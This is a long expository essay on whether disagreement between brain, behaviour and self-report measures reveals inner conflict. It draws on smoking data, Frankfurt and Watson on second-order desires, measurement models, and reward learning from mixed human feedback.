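# Disagreement between brain, behaviour and self-report as evidence of inner conflict

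## The three channels and what counts as inner conflict

A person's values are what the person is for or against, and how strongly. Nobody can observe them directly, so psychologists, economists and neuroscientists estimate them from three kinds of evidence, or channels: what people say about themselves, what they do, and what happens in their brains while they look at things or choose between them. Often the channels largely agree. Someone who says she likes coffee usually drinks it, and would pay for a cup. With cigarettes the channels frequently differ, and anyone modelling a smoker's values has to decide how to handle the difference.

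Channels disagree when they give different estimates of how much a person values the same thing. People are sometimes divided about what they want. A smoker, for example, may sincerely wish to be rid of cigarettes and also want the next one. Two channels that disagree about her might then both be right, although the usual response is to suppose that at least one is wrong.

### What each channel records

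A self-report is an answer, such as a rating on a scale from strong dislike to strong liking or a stated plan to quit before the summer. Reading a value from it means assuming that the person knows the value, is willing to disclose it and uses the scale roughly as other people do. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives evidence of how this goes wrong, from ratings of clinical psychologists by assessment staff, by teammates and by the psychologists themselves. The self-ratings leaned so far towards the favourable end that they covered a much narrower range. They also matched the other two sources less well than those two matched each other, though the staff had an advantage because they could see the teammates' ratings. Campbell and Fiske still concluded that self-descriptions, where they could be interpreted at all, could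 be taken as literally as the teammates' descriptions, rather than treated merely as symptoms to decode.

Behavioural measures record a choice or an amount of money, time or effort, such as which of two snacks a person takes, how many cigarettes she smokes in a day, or how long she stays in a shop. Interpreting them relies on a link between judgement and action that the philosopher Donald Davidson stated in 1970, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will*. If someone judges x better than y and believes herself free to do either, then she will do x, provided that she does one of them intentionally. An observer who infers values from choices reasons in the opposite direction, concluding from the fact that she did x that she thought x better. This inference also requires that she knew about the alternatives and could have chosen them. For example, driving to work in a town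 without buses shows little about how a commuter values buses.

Researchers mostly measure the brain channel with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They record the signal from a brain region while the person views or chooses an item, and they can select the region in advance. For example, *Coherent activity between brain regions that code for value* took two valuation areas from a meta-analysis of 206 studies, one in the ventral striatum (deep in the brain) and one in the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead).

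The evidence for treating such a signal as a measure of value comes from studies that compare it with what people will pay. *Economic value in the Brain*, a meta-analysis, pooled imaging studies that used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. A person bids for an item, a random draw sets the price, and she buys at that price if her bid was at least as high. Since her bid doesn't affect the price, she does best by bidding the most she would be willing to pay. The signal rose with the bid most consistently in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower part of the medial area, and also in the ventral striatum and several other regions.

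Comparing a cigarette with ten dollars also requires assuming that the brain values different things on one scale, a "common currency". Some evidence supports this. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes a meta-analysis in which the vmPFC was the only region whose activity was associated with the value of each type of reward separately. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* summarises an experiment in which Chib and colleagues found one area of the vmPFC that tracked the value of snacks, trinkets and money.

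Measuring values, though, requires inferring value from the signal, and other things can raise the signal. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* separated value from salience, which is roughly how much something matters to a person, whether it is good or bad. In 18 participants, vmPFC activity followed value with no detectable effect of salience, whereas ventral striatal activity followed both. Eighteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of salience in the vmPFC. A strong striatal response to a picture of a cigarette may therefore mean that the smoker wants it or that it alarms her.

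The brain channel also depends on the behavioural one. Researchers treat vmPFC activity as a sign of value because it rose with people's bids, which are behaviour. When a person's brain activity and behaviour disagree, the brain score still relies on a link that researchers established in cases where the two agreed.

### Inner conflict and its standard forms

Inner conflict is a state in which a person is moved towards an option and, at the same time or on reflection, against it. Disagreement is a mismatch between scores rather than a state of the person, so disagreement and conflict can each occur without the other. A bored respondent who ticks boxes at random will produce disagreement without being conflicted. Someone torn over a job offer may give middling answers and dither, producing three scores near zero that agree with each other.

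Philosophers have argued longest about akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. On Davidson's definition, a person acts akratically if she does x intentionally, believes she could do y instead, and judges that y would be better, all things considered. *Weakness of Will* borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Sam sits late at night beside a bottle of wine. He knows that a glass would be pleasant but would also give him a bad headache and spoil his rest before an important task. He judges that it would be better to abstain, but drinks anyway.

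Whether someone like Sam can exist matters for measuring inner conflict. Socrates denied that anyone acts against what he believes best. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains, likewise thought it impossible to do one thing while holding, genuinely and in the fullest sense, that one ought to do another. If they were right, Sam's drinking would show that he did not really hold the judgement he professed, and whenever people's words conflicted with their free actions, an observer could rely on the actions to tell what they really judged best.

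Most philosophers now accept that akrasia happens, but they disagree about how. Davidson explained it by separating two judgements. Sam concludes that abstaining is better given all his reasons, but then forms the plain verdict that drinking is better and acts on that. Bratman and Robert Audi objected that real akrasia includes acting freely against the plain verdict, which Davidson still does not allow. Gary Watson doubted that Sam acts freely at all. On his account Sam cannot resist the wine, and he differs from a compulsive drinker only because normal powers of self-control, had he developed them, would have enabled him to resist.

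The strict definition also requires the judgement and the action to occur at the same time, since otherwise Sam may have changed his mind. His answers to a questionnaire at breakfast therefore do not establish that a drink at midnight was akratic.

A different kind of conflict involves ego-dystonic urges and thoughts, which a person experiences as alien to, or at odds with, who she is. (The opposite is ego-syntonic.) The standard examples come from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people suffer intrusive thoughts and perform rituals to relieve the distress. *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* cites work by Purdon and colleagues in which repugnant thoughts tended to be ego-dystonic and inconsistent with the person's morals in a sample of people with OCD.

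In *Obsessionality & compulsivity*, Denys (2011) describes a young mother who keeps picturing herself strangling her small daughter. She does not want to harm the child, the thought horrifies her, and she avoids being alone with the girl. Whenever the thought comes, she washes her hands exactly eight times, and starts again if she makes a mistake.

Nothing in the case suggests that this woman values harming her daughter. She fears that she does, because to her the thought "says something about who I really am", and a model that treated frequent thoughts as a sign of wanting would give the same result. Conflict in the sense defined above is easier to see in her washing, which she feels driven to do and now finds more annoying than the thought itself. Denys also describes a man who was tormented by violent and sexual images in the morning but looked for similar images on the internet in the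 afternoon, and felt safe with those because he was in control. By his own account the content was the same, so a score for content alone could not show which experience was ego-dystonic.

Inner conflict is easiest to count when people's behaviour contradicts their stated intentions, and smoking is the obvious example. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed a national household survey for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2022, the latest year with an official figure, 67.7% of adult smokers wanted to quit. In the same survey, 53.3% had tried to quit in the past year, and 8.8% had quit within the year and stayed off cigarettes for at least six months.

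In newer figures, the US government's Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP) puts the share who tried at 54.9% in 2024 and the share who succeeded at 11.4%. The office adjusts both to a standard mix of ages, so they should be compared with its own 2022 figures, 55.3% and 9.6%. The share who tried has hardly changed, and the share who succeeded seems to have risen a little.

We cannot count the conflicted smokers by subtracting those who quit from those who wanted to quit. All these figures come from interviews, and nobody checked the 2022 answers with a biochemical test, so the "behaviour" here is what people remember and describe. VanFrank and colleagues warn that respondents may misremember or give answers because they sound good. Success also depends on more than motivation, and only 38.3% of those who tried to quit used counselling or medication. Menthol smokers were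 more likely than other smokers to want to quit (72.2% against 65.4%) and to try (57.3% against 50.4%), but they used treatment less, and their success rate was not reliably higher.

Smokers' attempts to quit don't simply follow from wanting to quit, either. Among smokers aged 18 to 24, 56.5% wanted to quit and 74.4% had made an attempt. This difference may partly reflect wide margins of error and the inclusion of people who had already quit in the count of attempts. Even so, far more smokers want to quit than succeed, in a population of about 28.8 million, and anyone who models smokers' values will routinely find disagreement between channels.

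### Why researchers look for agreement

The habit of treating disagreement as a defect has a respectable source in measurement theory. Campbell and Fiske argued that every test is a trait-method unit, meaning that a score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. A researcher who uses only one method cannot tell the two apart. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and setting out all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly, which is convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those measures share a method, which is part of discriminant validity. The methods should be as independent as possible, because two nearly identical questionnaires will also share errors.

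One of their examples, with data from 1934, shows why such a table is useful. Schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy and for honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings for courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The two sets of ratings evidently had a good deal in common because both were ratings. Without the second correlation, the first could be mistaken for a finding about character. The approach is still widely used, and Marsh et al., in a paper accepted in October 2025, call it highly cited.

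Agreement between unlike methods therefore supports a measure only up to a point. When two measures rise and fall together, something is probably causing both to change, but it may not be the value the researcher has in mind. Campbell and Fiske knew that methods can share more than they appear to. They thought that in practice researchers could perhaps hope only for "relative validity", evidence of something specific to a trait beyond what the methods have in common.

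Even with better methods, brain, behaviour and self-report could agree without showing what a person values. Suppose that after a night without nicotine, a smoker reports a stronger desire for a cigarette, lights one faster and shows a stronger vmPFC signal. The three measures agree because withdrawal affects all of them. Their agreement is good evidence that she craves the cigarette, but hardly evidence that she endorses the craving, meaning that she approves on reflection of being moved by it.

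### Ana and Ben

Two imaginary smokers illustrate the problem. Each has a made-up score from every channel for how much they value smoking, on a common scale where a positive number means in favour and a negative number means against.

| | Self-report | Behaviour | Brain measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Ben | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Ben's self-report, behaviour and brain response are all mildly favourable to smoking. Ana says she is firmly against it, but she smokes heavily, and her brain response to cigarettes is nearly as favourable as her behaviour. Putting a questionnaire, a cigarette count and a scanner signal on one scale takes statistical work that can go wrong, but this example assumes that someone has done it well.

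The multitrait-multimethod criteria apply to correlations across many people, so neither row of the table can pass or fail them. Still, a researcher used to these criteria would tend to trust Ben's scores and suspect a problem with Ana's. The researcher could be right, since Ana may be telling the interviewer what he wants to hear. But someone like Sam with his wine could produce the same pattern, and so could many of the smokers who told interviewers in 2022 that they wanted to quit.

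Campbell and Fiske left this possibility open. They disagreed with the physicist Percy Bridgman, who had held that two sets of operations strictly define two concepts, and they asked psychologists to show some convergence first. But they also expected later theory to explain what they called method variance through further psychological constructs. In Ana's case, an apparent effect of the method might be a second thing she wants.

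## Why disagreement can say more about a person's values than agreement

A researcher who trusts Ben's scores can at least state a result, which is that he is mildly in favour of smoking. Ana's scores yield no such figure. There is nevertheless an argument that an observer can learn something about Ana's values from her scores that nobody could learn about Ben's from his. It has three premises and a conclusion:

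1. What a person values depends partly on which of their desires they endorse.
2. Agreement between channels is compatible with endorsement, with habit and with never having reflected on the matter.
3. A stable disagreement, meaning one that recurs when researchers repeat the measurements, shows that some motive lacks the person's full support.
4. A stable disagreement therefore tells us something normative that agreement leaves open.

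"Normative" here means concerning what a person has reason to do, rather than what she will probably do. A shopkeeper can predict whether Ana will buy cigarettes tomorrow from how many she bought today, but a friend deciding whether to offer her one needs to know whether she endorses her own smoking.

### Desires about desires

The first premise comes from a debate about free will that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt shaped with his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in *Free Will* alongside his own reply. Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of that want is a second-order desire. He was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

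Frankfurt imagined three drug addicts with the same physiological addiction, all of whom give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the second desire to prevail. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore his craving if it faded. The wanton follows whichever desire is strongest and does not care which that is. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants his craving to determine what he does.

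The unwilling addict may complain that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. This is puzzling, because the craving is his. Frankfurt argued that when the addict forms a second-order volition, he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws himself from the craving.

### Watson's objection and Frankfurt's replies

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) agreed that some wants are more a person's own than others, but denied that desires about desires could explain why. A second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict adds a competing desire without giving any of them special authority. A person might care as little about which of her second-order desires prevails as the wanton cares about his cravings. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same question.

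Frankfurt had anticipated this regress in the 1971 essay, where he held that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. The commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no question about them remains. Watson called this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to consider desires of any higher order. If commitment is what ends the regress, he added, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and second-order desires become superfluous or at least secondary.

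Watson's own account starts from what a person thinks is good. He describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any value in what they want. More often, people see some value in a thing but want it more strongly than they themselves think that value warrants. Watson therefore distinguished a person's motivational system, which is whatever moves her to act, from her valuational system, which is the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what is best to do, all things considered. Roughly, her values are the ends and principles that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life.

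Frankfurt revised his answer several times. His essay *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988) compares the problem to checking a sum repeatedly, as Holton (2009) describes in *Identification*, lecture notes for a course at MIT. At some point the person settles on an answer and decides that it needs no more checking. Someone with conflicting desires can likewise decide to embrace one of them, and the rejected desire becomes an "outlaw". Holton doubts that such decisions would reliably make a person consistent. Someone might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each losing desire were rejected for good, the outcome would depend on which pair she compared first.

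In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes identification as acceptance. A person identifies with a desire when she consents to having it and to its influence on her, whether she welcomes it or is resigned to it. This usually happens without effort or notice, and Frankfurt calls it the default condition. Alternatively, she can externalise the desire by giving it no place among her preferences, however insistent it is. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, still questions how far Frankfurt's successive answers resolve the regress.

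Frankfurt and Watson agree that someone can want a thing strongly, and act on that want, without it being something she stands for. This is what the first premise needs, so the argument about disagreement does not depend on which of them is right. But Frankfurt in 1971 would have asked Ana whether she wants her craving to move her, while Watson would ask whether she thinks smoking is worth doing. A researcher who asks only how much she likes cigarettes does not address either question.

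Some philosophers would reject the premise. Watson quotes R. B. Perry, who held that anything a person likes or desires has value for that reason alone. On Perry's view, Ana has two values, one favouring cigarettes and one opposing them, and her disapproval of her craving does not make cigarettes any less valuable to her. The squash player is a hard case for this view, because it seems wrong to say that he places a small value on his opponent's injury and that other considerations merely outweigh it.

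### What agreement leaves open

Suppose researchers studied Frankfurt's three addicts. All three would take the drug, and since they share a physiological condition, a brain measure of craving might not separate them either. The unwilling addict would tell an interviewer that he wants to be free of the drug, so his words would conflict with his behaviour. The willing addict and the wanton could both truthfully say that they want it. For both, the brain measure, behaviour and self-report would agree, and nobody could tell from the scores which man embraces his addiction and which has never thought about it. Even the willing addict has not brought his desires into line with his wishes. As the philosopher Thomas Scanlon remarks, it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on.

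People's words and choices can also agree because an unnoticed influence has shaped both. *The Ethics of Alien Attitudes* recounts an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The participants favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it. If a participant had then bought the right-hand pair, her purchase would have matched her stated opinion, but she would presumably not have endorsed choosing stockings by their position.

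Watson's introduction to the 1982 anthology discusses a more troubling case, the citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to like their lot. They might well have the desires they want to have and act on them, in which case their brain activity, behaviour and self-reports would agree almost perfectly. Watson concedes that his own theory is no better than Frankfurt's at addressing where a person's higher attitudes came from.

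If people accept most of their desires by default, as Frankfurt came to think, then the agreement in Ben's scores is still modest evidence that he accepts his wish to smoke, because nothing suggests that he has rejected it. But acceptance is weaker than endorsement. Holton points out that, for Frankfurt, a person can identify with a desire without approving of it. If an interviewer asked Ben whether he approves of being moved by his wish to smoke, a sincere yes would be useful evidence of endorsement, but that evidence would come from the extra question and not from the agreement among the original scores.

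### What a stable disagreement shows

If Ana's self-report and behaviour scores are both accurate, and she did not change her mind between the two measurements, she cannot fully endorse her smoking. She might be fully against it, as the unwilling addict is against taking his drug, or she might be divided about it even on reflection. Frankfurt allowed for the second possibility in 1971, when he wrote that someone with an unresolved conflict among her second-order desires may have no settled preference about which first-order desire should move her.

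A person can support a desire a good deal without fully supporting it. Watson contrasts two men who disapprove of acting on their sexual desires. One thinks the desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to satisfy them. The other values sex but has decided that a celibate life would be more fulfilling, and he counts what he gives up as a loss. If either man lapsed, an observer would find the same disagreement between his words and his behaviour. Similarly, Ana might see no reason to satisfy her craving to smoke, or she might value the pleasure of smoking and count giving it up as a loss.

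Philosophers also dispute how much support a motive needs before acting on it reflects on the person. In *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, Gorman requires only slight approval. The approval condition is met if the process leading to the action disposes the person, on reflection, to approve at least minimally of being moved by her motive. Ana wants to quit smoking, but she might meet this condition if she values the conversations she has while smoking outside the office.

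Ana's self-report may also express something milder than rejection. A LessWrong *Book Review* of Frankfurt's essays summarises his view that regretting a passion does not make it external to the person if they go along with it willingly. A smoker who says "I wish I didn't" while smoking contentedly may be describing this kind of regret. On Watson's view, to value something is partly to want it, so if Ana were never at all inclined to quit, even when it was easy, this would count against her claim to value quitting.

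Disagreement also does not always mean that something has gone wrong. Frankfurt described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better, but does not want to take it. If he got his wish, a brain measure might indicate a strong craving even though he never took the drug, and he would be content with both. Frankfurt thought inner unity was worth hoping for, but *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues that treating a harmonious self as the ideal has substantial drawbacks. An observer can therefore accept that Ana is divided without assuming that she would be better off undivided.

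The argument also does not show which side is right. *The Ethics of Alien Attitudes* points out that an attitude someone discovers only from evidence about her behaviour or brain can be better or worse than the opinion she professes. Ana's objection to smoking might be a rule she absorbed in childhood and has never examined, and Watson would not count that as valuing.

The third premise fails if the disagreement comes from the measurement. Requiring the disagreement to be stable helps to exclude noise, since chance variation does not recur in the same direction every time, but it does not exclude systematic error. If Ana is embarrassed to admit that she enjoys smoking, she may give the same misleading answer at every interview, and her scores would then disagree as steadily as if she were torn about smoking.

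Where the disagreement does come from a divided person, it affects what others have reason to do for her. Many philosophers think that any desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. Frankfurt denies this, and says of a desire that "what it gives him is a problem", namely whether to identify with it. He imagines feeling, out of nowhere, a desire to kill his beloved son, and finds it preposterous to say that this would give him a weak reason to shoot his son, outweighed by stronger reasons. If Ana has externalised her craving, then by the same reasoning someone weighing up what is good for her should not count satisfying it as one of her goals.

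Watson grants that an unsatisfied desire can give a person a reason to act, because it makes her suffer and gets in the way of her other ends. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, which she can do by satisfying it or by other means, such as tranquillisers or cold showers (Watson's examples). A nicotine patch that worked might therefore spare Ana the discomfort of craving just as well as a cigarette. If a smoker valued smoking for its own sake, the patch would not give him what he valued. Ben may be such a smoker, but his three scores are not enough to tell.

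### How much more an observer learns

A calculation with invented numbers can make "more" precise. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a person is in conflict about smoking. The observer believes beforehand that one person in five is, so the prior probability is 0.2. Suppose also that the channels agree in 80% of people without a conflict and in 30% of people with one.

Among 1,000 people, 200 would be in conflict and 800 would not. The channels would disagree in 140 of the 200 and in 160 of the 800, so finding a disagreement raises the probability of conflict from 0.20 to 0.47 (140 of 300). The channels would agree in the other 60 people with a conflict and the other 640 without one, so finding agreement lowers the probability to 0.09 (60 of 700).

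Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far a piece of evidence has moved someone's beliefs. If the probability of conflict was p before the evidence and is q after it, the information gained, in bits, is

q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

By this measure the observer gains 0.26 bits from disagreement and 0.07 bits from agreement. She expected most people to be free of conflict and their channels to agree, so agreement largely confirms what she already thought. If she had expected four people in five to be in conflict, she would learn more from agreement.

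| Prior probability of conflict | Finding | Probability afterwards | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Agreement | 0.09 | 0.07 bits |
| 0.2 | Disagreement | 0.47 | 0.26 bits |
| 0.8 | Agreement | 0.60 | 0.15 bits |
| 0.8 | Disagreement | 0.93 | 0.10 bits |

Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement when conflict is uncommon, but not in general. With these rates of agreement, the two are equally informative when the prior probability of conflict is about 0.66. Smokers may be close to that point, since about two in three say they want to quit. If that share roughly matches the share in conflict, an observer would learn about as much from a smoker whose channels agreed as from one whose channels disagreed.

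Relative entropy measures how far the observer's belief has moved, not how certain she ends up. Disagreement raises her probability that a person is in conflict from 0.2 to 0.47, so she goes from fairly confident to almost as unsure as she could be. If she concluded that everyone with disagreeing channels was in conflict, she would be wrong in 160 out of 300 cases. Agreement moves her belief less but leaves her more certain.

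The calculation also concerns only whether there is a conflict. For judging how much Ben likes cigarettes, three matching scores may well be more useful than three that differ.

The result also depends on the quality of the measurements. Suppose the prior is still 0.2, but the channels are so unreliable that they agree in only half of the people without a conflict. Disagreement then raises the probability of conflict only from 0.20 to 0.26. The observer gains about 0.015 bits from it, less than the 0.024 bits she would gain from agreement. So even when conflict is uncommon, disagreement is more informative than agreement only if it is rare among people without a conflict.

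## How combining the channels erases conflict, and statistical models that keep it

An observer can learn from a disagreement between channels only if her analysis preserves it. Most standard ways of combining measurements remove it. The simplest is a composite score, which is a sum or weighted average of the channels' scores. Ana's scores of −2, +2 and +1.5 average 0.5. Ben scored 0.5 on every channel, so he has the same average, and anyone who sees only the averages will treat the two smokers alike.

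### What happens to the disagreement

One might expect a statistical model to report more uncertainty about Ana than about Ben, but a common one does not. Suppose each person has a single true value for smoking, v, and each channel's score equals v plus normally distributed error. Suppose also that the researcher knows the error variance to be 1 for every channel and starts from a flat prior, which treats all values of v as equally plausible. If the three scores have mean m, the probability of the scores given v is proportional to

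exp(−3(v − m)²/2) × exp(−Q/2),

where Q is the sum of the squared deviations of the three scores from their mean. Only the first factor contains v. Bayes' rule requires the researcher to divide by the total over all possible values of v, and the second factor then cancels. This leaves a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1/3.

Ana and Ben therefore get the same estimate, 0.5, and the same posterior variance, 1/3. The variance depends on the number of channels and their error variances, but not on how far the scores disagree. Scores of −100, 0 and 101.5 would give the same result.

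All the information about disagreement is in Q, which is 9.5 for Ana and zero for Ben. Ana's value is a useful warning, because if the model were right, fewer than one person in a hundred would have a Q this high. But Q doesn't show the direction of the disagreement. Someone who praises cigarettes but avoids them, with scores of +3, −1 and −0.5, has the same mean and the same Q as Ana.

The researcher could instead estimate the error variance from the scores. If the researcher used only Ana's scores, the 95% interval for her value would run from about −4.9 to 5.9. Her value would then seem poorly measured, when she may have two strong, opposed motives that the channels measured quite well. In practice, researchers usually estimate error variances from many people and apply them to everyone, which makes Ana's interval as narrow as Ben's again.

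Unequal weights don't solve the problem either. In this model, the best weight for a channel is inversely proportional to its error variance. If the researcher distrusts self-report and sets its error variance to 4, Ana's estimate rises to 1.33. If the researcher trusts self-report and sets the error variance of the other two channels to 4, her estimate falls to −0.75. Ben's estimate stays at 0.5 in both cases. Whether Ana is counted as for or against smoking therefore depends on the researcher's assumption about how accurate each channel is.

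### Common-factor and multitrait-multimethod models

A common-factor model derives the weights from the data. It attributes what several scores share to one hidden cause, the factor, and treats the rest of each score as specific to that measure or as error. Each channel's loading is its correlation with the factor when all scores are standardised, and the model estimates the loadings from the correlations between channels across many people.

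In a hypothetical sample of smokers, behaviour and brain response correlate at 0.5, while self-report correlates at only 0.2 with each. The loading for self-report is then √(0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5), or 0.28, and the other two loadings are 0.71. Squaring the loadings gives the share of each channel's variance that the factor explains, which is 50% for behaviour and for brain response but 8% for self-report. The model treats the other 92% of the variance in self-report as residual. When the researcher uses the model to score individuals, behaviour counts 4.6 times as much as self-report.

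The more often smokers say one thing and do another, the lower the loading for self-report becomes. So if conflict is widespread in the sample, the model will give little weight to self-report, the channel in which people express their objections. A test of fit can't detect this problem, because three loadings are enough to reproduce these three correlations exactly, whatever caused them.

Factor models built on Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix also add a method factor, which captures what measures share because they use the same method. A researcher might use brain, behaviour and self-report to measure how much people value each of three things: cigarettes, alcohol and idleness. If Ana condemns all three but indulges in them, her objections will lower her score on the self-report method factor. The model keeps her objections, but in a factor that researchers usually set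 aside as an artefact, mixed with any tendency to give respectable answers. If she objects only to cigarettes, her objection will mostly end up in the remainder.

Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, point out that the most common models of this type cannot separate a disagreement that reflects a measurement fault from one that carries real information. They object to using methods that assume only the shared variance matters when the unshared variance may matter too, but they do not think composite scores or factor models are wrong in themselves.

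### Reward learning from mixed feedback

Computer scientists often make the same assumption in reward learning, where they try to infer what a person wants from how the person acts and responds. They usually estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each course of action according to how much the person wants it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to treat many kinds of evidence as choices guided by one such function. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can infer that she preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. Similarly, someone who tells it to avoid the rug chose that instruction over others she might have given.

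In their model, a person chooses option c with a probability proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option stands for and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. If the observations are independent given the reward, a researcher can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. Each kind of evidence may have its own β, but r is the same for all.

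Suppose a program used this method on Ana. Let r be how much more reward she gets from smoking than from abstaining, and let β equal 1. The probability that she says she would rather not smoke is 1/(1 + eʳ), and the probability that she lights a cigarette is 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). The product of these probabilities is greatest when r is zero, so the program's best estimate is that she is indifferent.

More data make this worse. After fifty such statements and fifty cigarettes, the program's estimate is still zero, and its standard deviation has shrunk to about 0.2. A smoker who has shown her conflict a hundred times looks like someone who almost certainly doesn't care either way. The estimate becomes positive if the programmer gives the cigarettes a higher β than the statements, and negative if the statements get the higher one.

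Later work has mostly kept the single reward function. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten environments such as walking robots and merging cars. They then averaged the reward models learned from each kind, either equally or weighted by each model's certainty. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback in one environment but did no better than average in another. All the feedback came from simulated people with one true reward, so any disagreement was error, and the experiment could not show how the method would treat a person in inner conflict.

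Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, replaced such weighting with a Bayesian model in which every kind of feedback depends on the same reward, but each in its own way. The model allows for people using a rating scale unevenly, and it treats an emergency stop as more likely as the robot's poor choices accumulate. They report that learning from all the kinds of feedback together worked better than learning from any one, and they propose using the model's uncertainty to check how consistent the kinds are. However, in a model with only one reward, conflicting evidence does not reliably increase the uncertainty, as the calculation for Ana illustrates. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also uses one set of reward weights for every kind of feedback.

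Whether one reward function fits both what people say and what they do can depend on how researchers measure the attributes people care about. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much seven attributes of an AI assistant's answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. People who prioritised an attribute favoured answers from AI models that others perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the researchers' text-based measures of it. People's written comments matched their ratings better, since those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they rated.

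Researchers have begun to abandon the single reward function for modelling disagreement between people. If one user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, a shared reward model averages the two and satisfies neither, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) explains. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 result that even unlimited data would not fix this. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives each user a set of weights that combine a shared part with a personal deviation from it.

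These models still give each user one reward function, so Ana could get a personal value near zero but not two opposed values. One remedy is a model of choice with two systems of motivation. Another is to apply the same kind of split within a person, with a part shared across channels and a deviation for each channel. Psychologists already use models of this kind, several of which they developed for a problem that looks different.

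### Parents, teachers and children

Psychologists who assess children's mental health routinely ask a parent, a teacher and the child about the same symptoms, and routinely get different answers. A meta-analysis of 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986 found an average correlation of 0.28 between different types of informant. Another, of 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014, found the same average (reported in De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022, *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*). Random error can't easily explain a correlation this low, because informants of the same type, such as two parents, correlated at 0.60 in the earlier meta-analysis.

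De Los Reyes and colleagues contrast two explanations for why informants disagree about a child's behaviour. One, the depression-distortion hypothesis, is that informants are biased. For example, a depressed parent may notice and remember more bad behaviour than a teacher does. The other, situational specificity, is that children behave differently in different places and each informant sees only some of those places.

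The Operations Triad Model gives researchers terms for these possibilities. In converging operations, the reports support the same conclusion. In diverging operations, the reports disagree because of real variation in what the researcher wants to measure. In compensating operations, they disagree because of a measurement fault, such as one informant's bias or a less reliable questionnaire. Researchers are supposed to state which pattern they expect and then test it against other evidence. Ana's scores would show diverging operations if she is torn about smoking, and compensating operations if she is embarrassed to admit she enjoys it.

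The most persuasive tests compare the disagreement with behaviour that somebody else observed. In one study that Charamut and colleagues describe, some parents reported disruptive behaviour that the child's teacher did not. Those children were likely to be disruptive with their parents but not with other adults. Averaging the two reports would have made each child look moderately disruptive with all adults. Charamut and colleagues also list studies in which disagreements between informants predicted treatment outcomes, suicidal thoughts and lung function.

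It is harder to show that the disagreement itself predicts an outcome. Sloan, Forrester and colleagues (2024), in *Examining profiles of convergence and divergence in reports of parental warmth*, followed 687 families with a mother, a father and a child in the sixth grade. Children who perceived far less warmth than their parents did were more likely to have started using alcohol and marijuana by the ninth grade, while a moderate gap did not carry this risk. But a child who perceives far less warmth than the parents often perceives little warmth overall, and that alone might explain the result.

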